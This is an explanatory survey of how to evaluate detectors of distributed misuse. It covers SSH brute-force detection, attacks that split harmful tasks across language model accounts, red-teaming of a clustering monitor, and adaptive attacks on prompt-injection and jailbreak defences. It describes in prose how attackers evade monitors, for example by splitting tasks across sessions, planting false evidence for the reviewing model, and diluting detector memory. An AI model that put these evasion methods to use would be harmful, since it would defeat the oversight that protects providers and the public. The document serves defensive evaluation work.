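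Javed and Paxson (2013), in *Detecting Stealthy, Distributed SSH Brute-Forcing*, built a detector for such attacks and ran it on login records from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory for 2005 to 2012. They first removed the addresses that an ordinary limit would catch. Their detector then counts the failures in every batch of 100 login attempts at the whole site, whoever made them. Legitimate users averaged about 7 failures per batch. After a batch with *Y* failures, the detector updates a running total *S*:

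new *S* = the larger of 0 and (old *S* + *Y* − 12)

The detector raises an alarm when *S* exceeds 20. Subtracting 12 each time normally keeps the total near zero, but an attack that adds 10 failures to each batch increases it by about 5 per batch. Javed and Paxson calculated that the detector would detect such an attack after 5 batches, or about a day, and would raise two false alarms a year. Lowering the threshold to 10 would cut the delay to 3 batches but cause about one false alarm a month.

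A second, partly manual step looks for the addresses responsible, mainly by checking which ones tried the same servers or usernames. The detector flagged 99 periods of attack, of which Javed and Paxson judged nine to be false alarms. It identified 9,306 attacking machines, two of which had broken in, and mistook 37 innocent machines for attackers. Nobody knows how many slow attacks the records contain, so the detector's recall is unknown.

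The records also show that assuming login failures are independent can be misleading. Under that assumption, the number of failures per batch would have a standard deviation of about 2.6. The fitted value was 4.24, so the variance was nearly three times as large. A correlation of less than 0.02 between attempts is enough to produce that difference. Javed and Paxson point out that some users make more mistakes than others, and that somebody who has forgotten a password will probably fail again.

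They estimate an attacker could average up to 45 attempts a day without detection. At that speed, a list of 10,000 guesses would take more than seven months, which may be too slow to be worthwhile. However, about half of the large attacks on the laboratory were part of global campaigns. An attacker who is trying thousands of sites at once can go slowly at each of them and lose very little speed overall. An evaluator who measures speed at only one service could easily overestimate how much the attacker loses by going slowly.

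The running total can also miss a slow attack, because the detector subtracts the normal average plus 5 from each batch's count of failures. An attack that adds only 4 failures to each batch therefore doesn't make the total build up. At five batches a day, that attacker could make 7,300 attempts in a year and would trigger an alarm only if legitimate users happened to make unusually many mistakes.

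### A benchmark for detectors with memory

*Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) tests a similar problem with language models. The attacker has a weak model without safeguards and access to a strong model that refuses harmful requests. The attacker splits a harmful task into questions that look innocent, asks the strong model each one separately and has the weak model combine the answers. The defender runs the strong model and can see all of a user's requests across separate conversations. The attacker wins by completing the task undetected.

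The benchmark measures *misuse uplift*, which is how much more harm an attacker can do with the strong model than without it. This requires tasks that are too hard for the weak model and that the strong model refuses. Of 4,800 candidate biology questions, the benchmark kept 50. For each of these, other strong models agreed on the answer, a model with safety training refused to give it, and weak models got it wrong in at least four of five attempts. On its own, the weak model did little better than guessing. With up to twelve requests to a strong model per question, the attack's answers were correct for 46% to 81% of the questions, depending on the strong model.

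Splitting the task more finely improved the attacker's results. When the strong model would have answered a question directly, splitting it gave worse answers than asking it whole, but splitting still helped attackers who would otherwise have been refused. These are multiple-choice questions, and being able to answer them is far from being able to cause harm. The gain was also smaller on a second set of questions about cybersecurity.

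Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues measured detectability by having classifiers separate the attacker's requests from requests based on permitted questions about related subjects. This is a harder and more useful test than separating them from random conversations.

| Detector | Evidence used | AUC on split-up tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-Guard-3-8B, a safety classifier | One request | 0.60 |
| The same classifier, trained on examples of the attack | One request | 0.76 |
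| The trained classifier with memory | A user's most suspicious requests | 0.79 |
| Llama-3-70B, a larger language model | One request | 0.71 |
| The larger model with memory | A user's most suspicious requests | 0.86 |

Memory helped the larger model far more than the smaller one, which suggests that a detector needs some ability to reason about how requests fit together. But the comparison between detectors with and without memory isn't entirely fair, because the AUC measures how well the detector classifies users when it has memory and requests when it doesn't.

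For each user, the memory keeps a fixed number of the most suspicious-looking requests. An attacker can't push evidence out just by waiting, as they could with a record of the latest requests, but harmless requests can still displace that evidence if they look more suspicious. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues sampled histories of 10 to 400 requests and varied the share that were harmful. As that share fell, every detector became worse at finding the attack without many false alarms, though some of that loss is inevitable.

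The benchmark covers dilution within one user's history, but it doesn't vary how many accounts or days an attack uses. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could evade their defence by switching between accounts, but argue that new accounts cost money and that frequent switching might itself look suspicious. If switching does look suspicious, the total evidence would grow with the number of accounts, as in the example where attackers did best with 600 account-days. The benchmark doesn't test this. Other detectors, such as the clustering monitor described earlier, are designed to combine data from multiple accounts.

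### Recall as a surface

An evaluator can run the same attack with different numbers of accounts and over different durations, and report the detector's recall for each combination. As in tests of imitation, the evaluator should also report the attack's success rate for each one.

The next table uses the model with *W* = 60, correct linking, unlimited memory and a false-positive rate of 1% per group. It also assumes that an undetected attack reaches its goal 90% of the time if it takes one day, 80% if it takes five and 40% if it takes 25. Slower attacks perhaps succeed less often because the target fixes its weaknesses in the meantime. Each cell gives recall, then the share of all attacks that succeed undetected.

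| Accounts | 1 day | 5 days | 25 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 100%; 0% | 99.9%; 0% | 53%; 19% |
| 100 | 100%; 0% | 64%; 29% | 13%; 35% |
| 400 | 75%; 23% | 16%; 67% | 4%; 38% |
| 1,600 | 20%; 72% | 5%; 76% | 2%; 39% |

Recall is lowest for the 25-day attacks, but an attacker with 400 accounts does best by taking five days, because waiting longer causes more attacks to fail than it saves from detection. An attacker with only 100 accounts does slightly better by taking 25 days. The provider can use these figures to decide where improving recall would prevent the most harm.

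In this model, recall depends only on the number of accounts multiplied by the number of days, so 1,600 accounts for one day, 400 for five days and 100 for 25 days have similar recall, between 13% and 20%. A real detector may behave differently. If recall falls much faster with duration than with the number of accounts, the detector is probably losing older evidence. If it falls faster with the number of accounts, the detector is probably failing to link them. Twenty attacks per cell are enough to show a large difference, although the 95% interval for a recall of 50% would still run from about 30% to 70%. It makes sense to run more attacks in the cells where recall is changing quickly and fewer where it is close to 0 or 100%.

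Limited memory changes the calculation considerably. Suppose the detector adds up scores over *m* days and then deletes them, and *a* accounts carry out an attack that lasts *D* days, longer than *m*. Each period contains only *m*/*D* of the evidence, so the rise is

*W* × √*m*/(*D* × √*a*)

With limited memory, doubling the duration halves the rise, whereas with unlimited memory it would divide it by only about 1.4. For 100 accounts over 25 days, recall is 13% if the detector keeps the full history, 5% if it deletes scores every five days and 2% if it deletes them every day. All three figures are for a 1% chance of a false alarm over the whole 25 days. Otherwise, a detector with a short memory would get more chances to raise an alarm, and its recall would look better than it is.

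Privacy rules can limit how long a detector keeps data and how it links accounts. A provider may have promised to delete conversations after a month, or not to use payment details to connect accounts. The evaluator should run the test with only the records the detector will have in use, since testing on a complete archive would overstate its performance. Some detectors need little data. The login detector carries only one number from batch to batch, and a provider could keep a similar running score after deleting the text. But nobody could then reread the conversations to check an alarm, or add up old scores again after discovering a new link between accounts.

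Some methods look for patterns across many users while protecting their privacy. One is Clio, a 2024 system that groups millions of conversation extracts to find coordinated abuse, but Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues note that its developers published no quantitative evaluation. A provider considering a stricter privacy rule could have the evaluator measure the surface with and without the rule. In the example above, keeping scores for 25 days instead of five would raise recall from 5% to 13%, and people could then judge whether the gain justifies the longer retention.

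## Running an adaptive attack on the detector

A test that varies an attack's size and speed still uses attacks planned in advance. In an adaptive attack, the attacker builds each attempt on the last, so the test's result depends on who attacks, what they know and how long they keep trying.

### Freezing the detector and defining success

The evaluator first freezes the detector's models, thresholds, rules for linking accounts and data retention period. If the developers repair a weakness halfway through, the attempts before and after the repair test two different detectors. The detector should still keep storing data as it would in normal use, with innocent traffic running alongside the attack. The evaluator should also report the false-positive rate on that traffic.

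The attackers need a goal and a way to prove they reached it. For break-ins, evaluators often hide a secret string on a practice server, so anyone who submits it must have got in. For an influence campaign, the goal might be a set number of views from simulated users.

Some attacks fail even though the detector never flags them. Suppose that out of 100 campaigns, the detector flags 40 in time, 25 reach their goal, and 35 fail for other reasons. Recall is 40%, but only 25% of the campaigns succeed. The evaluator should report how many campaigns fall into each of the three groups.

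Brown and colleagues tested how much disguise reduced their own simulated attacker's success. A weak AI model plans a break-in and hands pieces of it to agents that run a stronger model. The weak model alone solved none of ten hard practice tasks. With the agents' help, it solved 40% when it didn't disguise the pieces and about 37% when it did. With a more capable planner, the figures were 100% and 90%. Ten tasks are too few to measure the drop precisely, but the attack clearly still worked when disguised.

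Automatic checks can overcount or undercount successful attacks. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked defences for single language models with software that learned from its scores. Against one defence, the software learned to score highly by repeating a phrase many times, which revealed almost nothing about the defence. In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026) had AI models attack one another and counted 108 successes in 945 contests, but a broader check of the same transcripts found 152. A person should therefore read the attacks counted as successes and a sample of those counted as failures.

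### How much the attackers may know

| Access | What the attackers learn | Reason to test it |
|---|---|---|
| None | Only public information about such detectors | Shows how the detector copes with people who haven't studied it |
| Yes-or-no feedback | Whether the provider has blocked a request or account | Most real attackers can learn at least this much |
| Scores | How suspicious each request or group looks | Attackers can find weaknesses in fewer attempts |
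| Full design | Code, settings and rules for linking accounts | The result still holds if the details leak |

Attackers with no access can't adapt to the detector, so their campaigns are effectively a new static test set. Yes-or-no feedback is the most realistic of the four, as long as it arrives as it would in practice. If a provider closes accounts in weekly batches, attackers can't easily tell which request got them caught, so a test with instant feedback would let them learn faster than real attackers could.

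Scores help an attacker because they show whether a change was an improvement even when the attempt still fails. In the earlier example of six accounts, the detector flags any group whose total exceeds 1.5. An attacker who lowers the total from 1.95 to 1.60 can see the progress from the scores, but would see only two failures from yes-or-no feedback. Few outsiders see a provider's scores, although some could build an imitation of the detector and practise on that.

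Testing against attackers who know the detector's full design also covers attackers who know less, provided those attackers have no more skill or budget. Nasr and colleagues found that secrecy helped MELON a little. MELON protects AI agents by running them twice and comparing what they do. Their attack on it succeeded 95% of the time with full knowledge of the defence and 76% of the time with none.

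Testing at two levels of attacker access is more informative than testing at one. If recall is 80% against attackers who get yes-or-no feedback and 30% against attackers who know the design, the provider learns how much the detector depends on secrecy. An evaluator who can test at only one level should usually choose full access, because the failure of uninformed attackers is little evidence that informed ones would fail. The attackers can practise on a private copy of the detector, but the scored attempts should run on the frozen system with a limited number of accounts.

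### Setting a budget and plotting recall against effort

Nasr and colleagues argue for assuming that attackers have a large amount of computing power, because they want to know whether a defence works at all rather than how hard it is to break. By their standard, a defence that a cluster of graphics processors can break in 24 hours isn't secure. This makes sense for harmful prompts, which anyone can copy once they have been found. Cost matters more for campaigns, because each one needs its own accounts, and a detector that forces attackers to buy ten times as many may deter most of them.

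The evaluator can serve both purposes by setting the largest budget available and recording how the attackers use it, so that readers can look up the result for a smaller budget. The record of each attempt should include the idea behind it, the accounts, time and queries it used, the detector's version and scores, the time of the first flag, and whether the attackers reached their goal. It should also cover failed and abandoned attempts, because otherwise readers can't tell how many tries the attackers needed to succeed.

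To plot recall against effort, the evaluator can pause the attack at regular intervals, take the best strategy so far and run it again many times. The figures below are invented.

| Effort spent | Strategies tried | Recall on the best strategy so far |
|---|---|---|
| None (fixed test) | – | 90% |
| 1 week | 10 | 75% |
| 4 weeks | 40 | 52% |
| 8 weeks | 80 | 48% |

The new runs are necessary because the strategy that did best out of many may have done so by luck. Suppose attackers try 30 strategies ten times each, and the detector's true recall is 80% against every one. There is then a 63% chance that at least one strategy will escape detection in half or more of its runs. Fifty new runs of that strategy would probably show recall close to 80%.

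In the table, recall hardly falls between weeks four and eight, possibly because these attackers ran out of ideas. Other attackers might have kept finding new ones.

A group-level detector's memory may still hold evidence from earlier attempts, which can affect the new runs. The evaluator can run the best strategy twice, once with the memory restored to its state before the exercise and once with all the attackers' previous activity still stored. The difference in recall shows how much the stored activity helps the detector.

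### A clustering monitor and its fixed test

Brown and colleagues' monitor clusters similar conversations and has a second language model review the suspicious clusters. For the fixed test, they inserted 50 attacks into records of AI agents doing ordinary coding and web tasks. They repeated the test with five different samples of innocent conversations.

| Innocent conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Recall | False-positive rate |
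|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Clustering | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
| 10 | Per-account | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 100 | Clustering | 65.8% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Per-account | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Clustering, more sensitive setting | 85.0% | 4.30% |
| 100 | Per-account, more sensitive setting | 85.0% | 9.01% |

The clustering monitor did better at both levels of background traffic, though its recall fell when there was more innocent traffic. With only 50 attacks, the 95% interval for a recall of 65.8% runs from about 52% to 77%. Changing the innocent conversations five times doesn't narrow this interval much, because the attacks stayed the same. The comparison between the monitors is more reliable than the interval suggests, because both faced the same attacks.

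Brown and colleagues built these attacks so that each conversation would look harmless on its own, which made them a hard test for the per-account monitor. No part of the attacks targeted the clustering. The 65.8% is therefore weak evidence about an attacker who knows that a monitor is grouping similar conversations and tries to disrupt the grouping.

### Two months of attacks on the monitor

To find out, the six red-teamers attacked successive versions of the monitor over two months. They made more than 100,000 attacks in 2,985 sessions under 1,159 user names. Their goals were break-in exercises that the monitored model, GPT-5.2, could solve but weaker models generally couldn't, so a success would show that GPT-5.2 had given them real help. They could see the monitor's scores and clusters, had full access to its design, and could clear its memory and start again.

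The team found two weaknesses. Related activity could be split between neighbouring clusters, which delayed the review. Ambiguous conversations could also stay in a cluster's memory too long and cause false alarms. The second weakness matters to innocent users even if no attacker exploits it, and the team might have overlooked it if they had searched only for missed attacks.

Brown and colleagues then changed the monitor to compare each request with a set of related clusters instead of a single one. To reduce false alarms, they also added the deduplication and suspicion ranking described earlier.

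The next table gives the catch rates for the team's four strategy families, where Brown and colleagues report them.

| Strategy family | Sessions caught |
|---|---|
| Planting false evidence to mislead the reviewing model | 528 of 644 (82%) |
| Splitting a task within one conversation | 29 of 29 |
| Splitting a task across sessions and accounts | No rate given |
| Presenting harmful work as routine | No rate given |

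The missing rates matter because the monitor exists to catch tasks split across accounts, and Brown and colleagues give no overall catch rate for that family. The two families with rates cover 673 sessions, which would leave about 2,300 of the 2,985 sessions without a rate. A graph shows that the monitor flagged the two families without rates more often as related activity built up, but not what share it eventually caught.

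The reported rates are hard to interpret because Brown and colleagues don't say which version of the monitor each session faced. The 528 catches could be 201 out of 300 (67%) on an early version and 327 out of 344 (95%) on the last one. The catch rate could also have fallen over time, if the attackers improved faster than the monitor did.

A campaign can include several sessions. If a session escapes detection 18% of the time and attempts are independent, an attacker who tries five times has a 63% chance of escaping at least once. The real chance should be lower against a monitor that keeps track of earlier attempts. It is also unclear how many of the 116 missed sessions ended with the task solved.

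Brown and colleagues report no new attack on the finished monitor. Their repairs address the weaknesses the team found, but nobody has shown that a new team would fail to evade the monitor, or that the repairs didn't create new weaknesses. They also give no false-positive rate for the exercise and don't say how much innocent traffic was mixed in with the attacks. If a red-teamer's private copy contained little innocent traffic, the attacks would have been easier to link than in the fixed test.

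The red-teamers were among the paper's authors, so the exercise wasn't an independent test. Knowing the monitor well probably helped them find weaknesses, but the exercise was more useful for developing the monitor than for evaluating it. Another team could do both by keeping two of its six attackers away from the project until the monitor is final, then giving them several weeks to attack it.

Replaying the old attacks can't replace that last step. Jain and colleagues replayed 62 successful attacks without changes. The attacks succeeded in 67% of trials against the model they had originally beaten and in 12% of trials against other models. A repaired monitor may likewise stop most of the old attacks but still miss new ones tailored to it.

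### Attackers who repeat themselves

Surprisingly, the monitor also helped against ordinary jailbreaks, which are attempts to talk a model into breaking its rules. It helped because the attackers often reused variants across accounts.

As related activity built up in other sessions, the monitor flagged a larger share of requests. Activity within a single conversation had a smaller effect, with the flagging rate rising early and then levelling off as the conversation grew longer. These results fit the idea that comparing sessions helps the monitor beyond just giving it more text to read.

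Part of the rise may have another explanation. Sessions preceded by a lot of related activity probably came later in the exercise, when the team was attacking improved versions. An evaluator could separate the two effects by replaying the same late sessions to one frozen version, with and without the earlier activity in its memory.

Attackers can also stop reusing the same approach across accounts. Working out a new one for every account takes effort, which is presumably why the red-teamers didn't do it, but software can increasingly supply the variety. Brown and colleagues warn that an attacker "who works very hard to obfuscate their tasks" can still hide evidence. A useful follow-up would tell half the attackers that repetition helps the detector catch them and measure how much recall falls.

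### Evidence from defences of single models

Much larger adaptive tests exist for defences that protect one model from one user or one piece of text. Nasr and colleagues attacked 12 of these defences, most with reported attack success rates near zero. Some were meant to stop jailbreaks, and others were meant to stop prompt injections, in which text that a model reads contains an attacker's instructions. Their software proposed attacks, scored the results and revised the best ones. More than 500 people also took part in a competition with $20,000 in prizes.

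The attacks succeeded at least 90% of the time against ten of the 12 defences, with at least one underlying model for each. They succeeded 71% of the time against PIGuard. The test of Data Sentinel used a different measure, but the attack got past it in every case. The next table shows results for defences of Gemini 2.5 Pro, including the share of ordinary tasks that the defended model still completed.

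| Defence | Success of a fixed attack | Success of the adaptive search | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 74% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 72% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 59% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 39% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 58% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 39% |

PIGuard resisted the attacks best, so an evaluator who looked only at the attacks might have recommended it. But the model it protected completed only about half as many ordinary tasks as the same model did without a defence.

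With GPT-5 Mini as the underlying model, the fixed attack failed every time, with or without a defence, so its results couldn't be used to tell a defended model from an undefended one. The adaptive search succeeded 75% of the time against the undefended model and 47 to 81% of the time against the defended versions.

People did better than automated search when Nasr and colleagues compared the two on 29 combinations of task, model and defence. The search beat 69% of the combinations, with up to 800 queries for each. People collectively beat all 29, and the best individual who tried them all beat 75%. Most human attempts failed, and in one contest only 0.3% of submissions succeeded. An average over attempts would have made the defence in that contest look almost perfect, even though somebody got past it.

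Jain and colleagues show how an attacker's success grows with repeated attempts. Their attacker controls some of the text an AI agent has to process, such as a support ticket, and tries to make the agent break a rule. The attacker has up to 15 rounds and sees the agent's response each time, but the agent starts afresh in every round.

| Rounds allowed | Contests the attacker won |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3% |
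| 3 | 3.7% |
| 5 | 5.1% |
| 10 | 9.0% |
| 15 | 11.4% |

The success rate rose from 0–1% in the first round to 7.9–16.8% by the fifteenth, depending on the model under attack. Jain and colleagues gave a slightly higher range, 8.3–19.0%, in the abstract for ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference.

Repetition alone could produce a rise like this. The first-round figure is based on three successes in 945 contests, so the true rate could be as high as 0.9%. At that rate, fifteen independent tries would produce at least one success about 13% of the time. A separate experiment with Jain and colleagues' attackers gives better evidence of learning. Attackers who could see their earlier attempts won 13 of 36 contests, while attackers who couldn't won none of 36, although both had 15 tries. That experiment covered only three of the benchmark's 21 scenarios.

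### Why group-level detectors may fare differently

In these tests, an attacker can fail hundreds of times with almost no penalty, but one who fails against a group-level detector may lose the accounts involved. If every attempt uses six accounts and the provider closes them all, 800 attempts would use up 4,800 accounts. The attacker also learns less from closures than from a model's reply, particularly if the closures come days later.

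The single-model defences also judged each attempt without a record of earlier ones. When Jain and colleagues gave the model under attack a memory of earlier rounds, the attacker's wins fell from 31 of 54 contests to 17. But nearly all of that fall came from one scenario, where wins dropped from 13 of 18 to 1. In the other two scenarios combined, wins fell only from 18 to 16. The memory also belonged to the model under attack rather than to a monitor that compares accounts, so the result is at most a hint that memory can help.

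A campaign usually needs more steps than a prompt injection. If each step has a 95% chance of passing unnoticed and the steps are independent, a campaign of 20 steps has a 36% chance of finishing undetected. Some campaigns also can't avoid sharing a target.

Other differences favour the attackers. They can change the number of accounts, the timing and the division of work as well as the wording, while the detector has to link the right accounts and avoid flagging innocent groups whose members act alike. A 90% success rate against single-model defences is therefore not a reliable forecast for attacks on a group-level detector, where the rate could be higher or lower. It does show that a defence that does well against known attacks can do much worse against new ones.

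### A weak adaptive test

*BlindGuard* (Miao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) looks for compromised agents in a group of AI agents that answer questions together. It turns each agent's reply into an embedding and combines that with the average embedding of the agents that agent talks to and the average for the whole group. A network trained on normal replies, some with random noise added to imitate attacks, then places similar agents close together. An agent gets a higher suspicion score the less it resembles the others on average. In the main tests exactly three agents are compromised, and BlindGuard flags the three with the highest scores.

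The adaptive test changed one attack prompt to ask the compromised agents to make their arguments for a wrong answer sound more like the reasoning behind the right one. The table compares this attack with the ordinary one on the same questions. The layouts describe which agents can talk to each other, and attack success is measured after three rounds of discussion.

| Layout | AUC, ordinary attack | AUC, adaptive attack | Success, ordinary attack | Success, adaptive attack |
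|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 0.80 | 0.77 | 24% | 21% |
| Tree | 0.75 | 0.76 | 24% | 28% |
| Star | 0.86 | 0.84 | 22% | 21% |
| Random | 0.75 | 0.78 | 30% | 21% |

Miao and colleagues conclude that BlindGuard is robust to the adaptive attack, but their test shows only that one guess about how to evade the detector failed. The attackers got no feedback and never revised the guess. Their modified prompt was barely harder to detect than the original, and it succeeded less often in three of the four layouts.

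Miao and colleagues' analysis of BlindGuard's mistakes also contains a better idea for an attack. They describe compromised agents that escaped detection because they stayed on topic and added plausible qualifications. An adaptive attacker would have started from those cases and kept improving them. Miao and colleagues acknowledge that attacks designed to stay close to normal behaviour might get through, and they leave defences against such attacks to future work.

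Several signs suggest that an adaptive attack was too weak to show much:

- The adaptive attack does no better than the ordinary one, as with BlindGuard.
- Success is still rising when the budget runs out. In the contests of Jain and colleagues, it was still rising after 15 rounds.
- Extra knowledge doesn't help. When Jain and colleagues gave the attacker instructions written for a model with memory, it won only 8 of 54 contests against such a model, fewer than the 17 it had won with the wrong instructions. A capable attacker should have been able to do at least as well.
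- One AI model generates all the attacks. In the same benchmark, Claude Opus 4.6 won 17% of its contests as the attacker and GPT-5.4 won 5%, so a test with GPT-5.4 alone would have made every defender look safer. Some models also refuse to write certain attacks.
- The attackers mostly fail because they can't do the underlying task, whether or not the detector is switched on.
- The log contains hundreds of attempts but only one or two ideas. Counting attempts is easy, and judging whether they are really different takes a separate measurement.
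- The developers can describe an attack that might work, and nobody has tried it.

The evaluator can also check the attackers' ability by giving them a weakened detector, such as one that no longer links accounts. If they can't beat it within the budget, their failure to beat the full detector is no evidence that it is robust.

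## Simulating populations of attackers that learn

Human red-teamers are slow and expensive, while a simulated attacker can make thousands of attempts on any detector and start again when the detector changes. But a single simulated attacker tends to settle on whatever works first. In *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, Tava (2026) trained one language model to write prompts that would get another to comply with harmful requests, rewarding it only for success. After twelve training updates against a fixed defender, the prompts it wrote for the same request varied half as much as before training. Against a defender that also learned, the prompts kept 89% of their original variety, but Tava found that training against a learning defender only delayed the narrowing.

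New prompts that resembled earlier successes worked 10 to 15 percentage points more often than those that resembled failures, so training probably pushed the attacker towards prompts like its earlier successes. Tava ran each version of the experiment only once, so a repeat could give quite different figures. Still, a detector that defeats an attacker like this may have learned to recognise only one method of attack. An evaluator can reduce that risk by simulating attackers that start with different habits and have different goals.

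Tian and Rizoiu built such a population for influence operations in a system called IO-AI. They used 20 campaigns from Twitter's archive, 12 for training and 8 held out for testing, along with ordinary accounts matched by topic and activity level.

### Starting behaviour and rewards

In each IO-AI game, an agent runs one account against a detector that reads the account's history post by post. For each new post, the agent chooses an emotion, whether to write or retweet, and how long to wait. A fixed language model then writes the text. After each post, the detector flags the account, passes it as innocent or waits for more posts. The agent can tell whether the game is continuing but doesn't see the detector's scores.

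The agents have three starting behaviours. The cloned start imitates the archived campaigns. The engagement start is a clone that Tian and Rizoiu tuned to prefer posts likely to attract reactions. The evasion start is a clone that has already learned to get past a separate, fixed detector.

| Player | Reward |
|---|---|
| Detector | +1 for a correct decision, −1 for flagging an innocent account, −2 for passing a campaign account, and a small cost for each wait |
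| Agent that wants to evade | +1 if passed, −1 if flagged |
| Agent that wants engagement | A score for the reactions each post is predicted to get |
| Agent that wants both | Half the evasion reward plus half the average engagement score |

The detector's rewards determine how cautious it should be. If an account has probability *p* of belonging to a campaign, flagging it gives an average reward of 2*p* − 1 and passing it gives 1 − 3*p*, so flagging is better when *p* is above 0.4. A provider more concerned about false alarms than these rewards imply would need different ones, which might produce a different detector.

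Combining three starts with three goals gives nine games in which the agent adapts. In a tenth, the agent keeps its cloned behaviour and only the detector learns. Across 45 training runs of the first nine games, the agent's goal explained 69% of the variation in how much it improved at avoiding a fixed detector, and its start explained 18%. An evaluator who can run only a few simulated attackers should therefore probably vary their goals before their starts.

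A simulated attacker also has to remain believable. In the games with the cloned start, Tian and Rizoiu reduce the agent's reward when its behaviour moves away from the archived campaigns. Without that penalty, agents evaded detection 5 to 8 percentage points more often, but the similarity of their posting sequences to the originals fell from 0.71 to 0.42. A real operator might change its behaviour in the same way, or might find the new behaviour no longer serves the campaign.

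### Taking turns and remembering old opponents

Co-evolution trains the two players in turn. The agent plays a batch of games and learns from the results while the detector stays fixed. Then the detector learns from campaign accounts and innocent ones while the agent stays fixed. In IO-AI both get the same number of updates, but the detector gets some training first so that the agent doesn't start against an opponent that guesses at random. Training stops when both players' rewards and the detector's miss rate have levelled off, or when the budget runs out.

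If the detector and the agent each train only against the other's latest version, they can cycle through the same behaviours without improving. For example, the detector might learn to flag fast posting, so the agent slows down. The detector then learns to flag slow, regular posting but stops flagging fast posting, so the agent can return to its original behaviour. To prevent this, Tian and Rizoiu keep every version of the detector and every batch of agent behaviour, and draw some training opponents at random from this store. *FORK* (Man, Shang and colleagues, 2026) keeps earlier versions for the same reason when training a guardrail for AI agents.

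Attackers also benefit from training against varied opponents. In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) trained an attacking model against many defenders at once so that it wouldn't just learn the quirks of one. However, *PoolFlip* (2025), a study of simulated cyber defence, cites earlier findings that training carries over best to new opponents whose strategies resemble a mixture of those already met.

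### Cross-play

During co-evolution, the opponent keeps changing, so a player's results don't show whether it is improving. Cross-play solves this by freezing every version of both players and testing every attacker against every detector.

In *Enhancing LLM-Based Social Bot via an Adversarial Learning Framework*, Kong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a tweet-writing bot against a detector for four rounds. When each detector faced the bot version from its own round, F1 fell from 0.85 to 0.55. Results for every pairing of detector and bot version show that both improved, which the same-round scores alone could not establish. Later detectors did better on average across all the bots, but the bot improved more, and average F1 across all the detectors fell from 0.77 against the first version to 0.45 against the last. However, one detector did worse than its predecessor against an early bot,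 which Kong and colleagues suggest may be due to overfitting.

Cross-play also shows whether attackers rank in the same order of difficulty against different defenders. *CoER* (2026) examined attackers that hide instructions in text read by AI agents. Training raised the attacker's success rate against one fixed defender from 39% to 66%, but the ranking of attackers varied between defenders. The hardest attacker for one detector may therefore be a poor test of another.

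Tian and Rizoiu use cross-play to plan the training of a final detector. They test the agents from all ten games against all ten detectors and rank each agent by its average miss rate. The final detector trains on the easiest agent first and moves to the next one when its error rates are low enough or a time limit runs out. The order made a surprisingly large difference. Against the agents with the evasion start, the detector scored 0.78 when it trained from easy to hard, 0.70 in random order and 0.63 from hard to easy.

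These scores are macro F1, the average of the F1 for campaign accounts and the F1 for innocent ones. The tests contain equal numbers of both kinds of account, so random guessing scores about 0.5 and labelling every account innocent scores 0.33.

### What training on a population achieved

Detectors did much worse on state actors they had not been trained on, even without adaptation by the attackers. Three detectors that used the text of posts, how the posts spread, or both had average F1 scores of 0.84 to 0.92 when trained and tested on the same actor, but only 0.52 to 0.55 when tested on a different one, which is hardly better than guessing. Tian and Rizoiu then compared detectors trained only on archived campaigns with detectors trained against simulated agents.

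| Training | Against cloned start | Against engagement start | Against evasion start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 archived campaigns only | 0.47 | 0.65 | 0.28 |
| Agents with the cloned start | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.31 |
| Agents with the engagement start | 0.61 | 0.86 | 0.44 |
| Agents with the evasion start | 0.58 | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Agents from all ten games, easy to hard | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.78 |

A detector trained against one kind of agent averaged 0.77 against that kind and 0.56 against the other two. An evaluator who simulated only that kind would see a large improvement that mostly didn't carry over to the others.

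The final detector missed 15% of adaptive accounts, compared with 43% for the detector trained only on archives. Their false-positive rates were similar, at 10% and 12%. However, the agents in these tests came from the games on which the final detector had trained, so their strategies were familiar even though the accounts' histories were new. The drop from 43% to 15% therefore doesn't show how well the detector would do against unfamiliar strategies.

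On real campaigns from unseen actors, which are a fairer test, F1 rose from 0.62 to 0.81. The improvement was also largest where the training data was least relevant. When Tian and Rizoiu trained on data from 2018 and 2019 and tested on data from 2021, the archive-only detector scored 0.55 and the final one 0.79. When they added 2020 to the training data, the scores were 0.74 and 0.86. But IOHunter, a published detector that combines links between accounts with a language model, reached 0.79 on the unseen actors without simulated opponents. The final detector's lead of 0.02 is smaller than the variation between training runs.

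### Re-attacking the frozen detectors

To test for new weaknesses, Tian and Rizoiu froze four of their detectors and trained new evading agents against each for 100 rounds. The table gives the share of campaign accounts that each detector missed, first for the original agents and then for the new ones.

| Frozen detector | Cloned start | Engagement start | Evasion start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on archives only | 41% → 78% | 28% → 52% | 46% → 81% |
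| Trained against evasion-start agents | 33% → 64% | 24% → 41% | 19% → 31% |
| Trained against all agents, random order | 22% → 37% | 17% → 26% | 21% → 34% |
| Trained against all agents, easy to hard | 15% → 23% | 12% → 18% | 16% → 22% |

The final detector did best, missing 18 to 23% of the new agents' accounts. This is better evidence than the original 15% because these agents had adapted to the finished detector. But they used the same three starts and could change only the emotion, type and timing of posts, so they couldn't go beyond the choices the detector had trained on.

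A longer attack might also have done more damage. The final detector's miss rate rose by 6 to 8 percentage points over the 100 rounds, and Tian and Rizoiu don't show whether it was still rising at the end. The results also call for some caution because they evidently depend a lot on the choice of test accounts. Two of the new agents pushed the random-order detector's miss rate above 50% on the data used to monitor the attack, but the rates in the final test were 37% and 34%. The final detector's miss rate never passed 50% on either dataset.

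None of the six published detectors in the comparison was tested against a re-attack. IOHunter did about as well as the final detector on unseen actors, but without that test nobody knows whether it would do better or worse against one.

### When wanting attention helps the detector

Some of the agents that pursued engagement became easier to catch. Those with the cloned start gained about 6 predicted reactions per post, but the share that survived to the end of the game against a fixed detector fell by 11 percentage points. Those with the evasion start gained 5 reactions per post, and their survival rate fell by 5 points.

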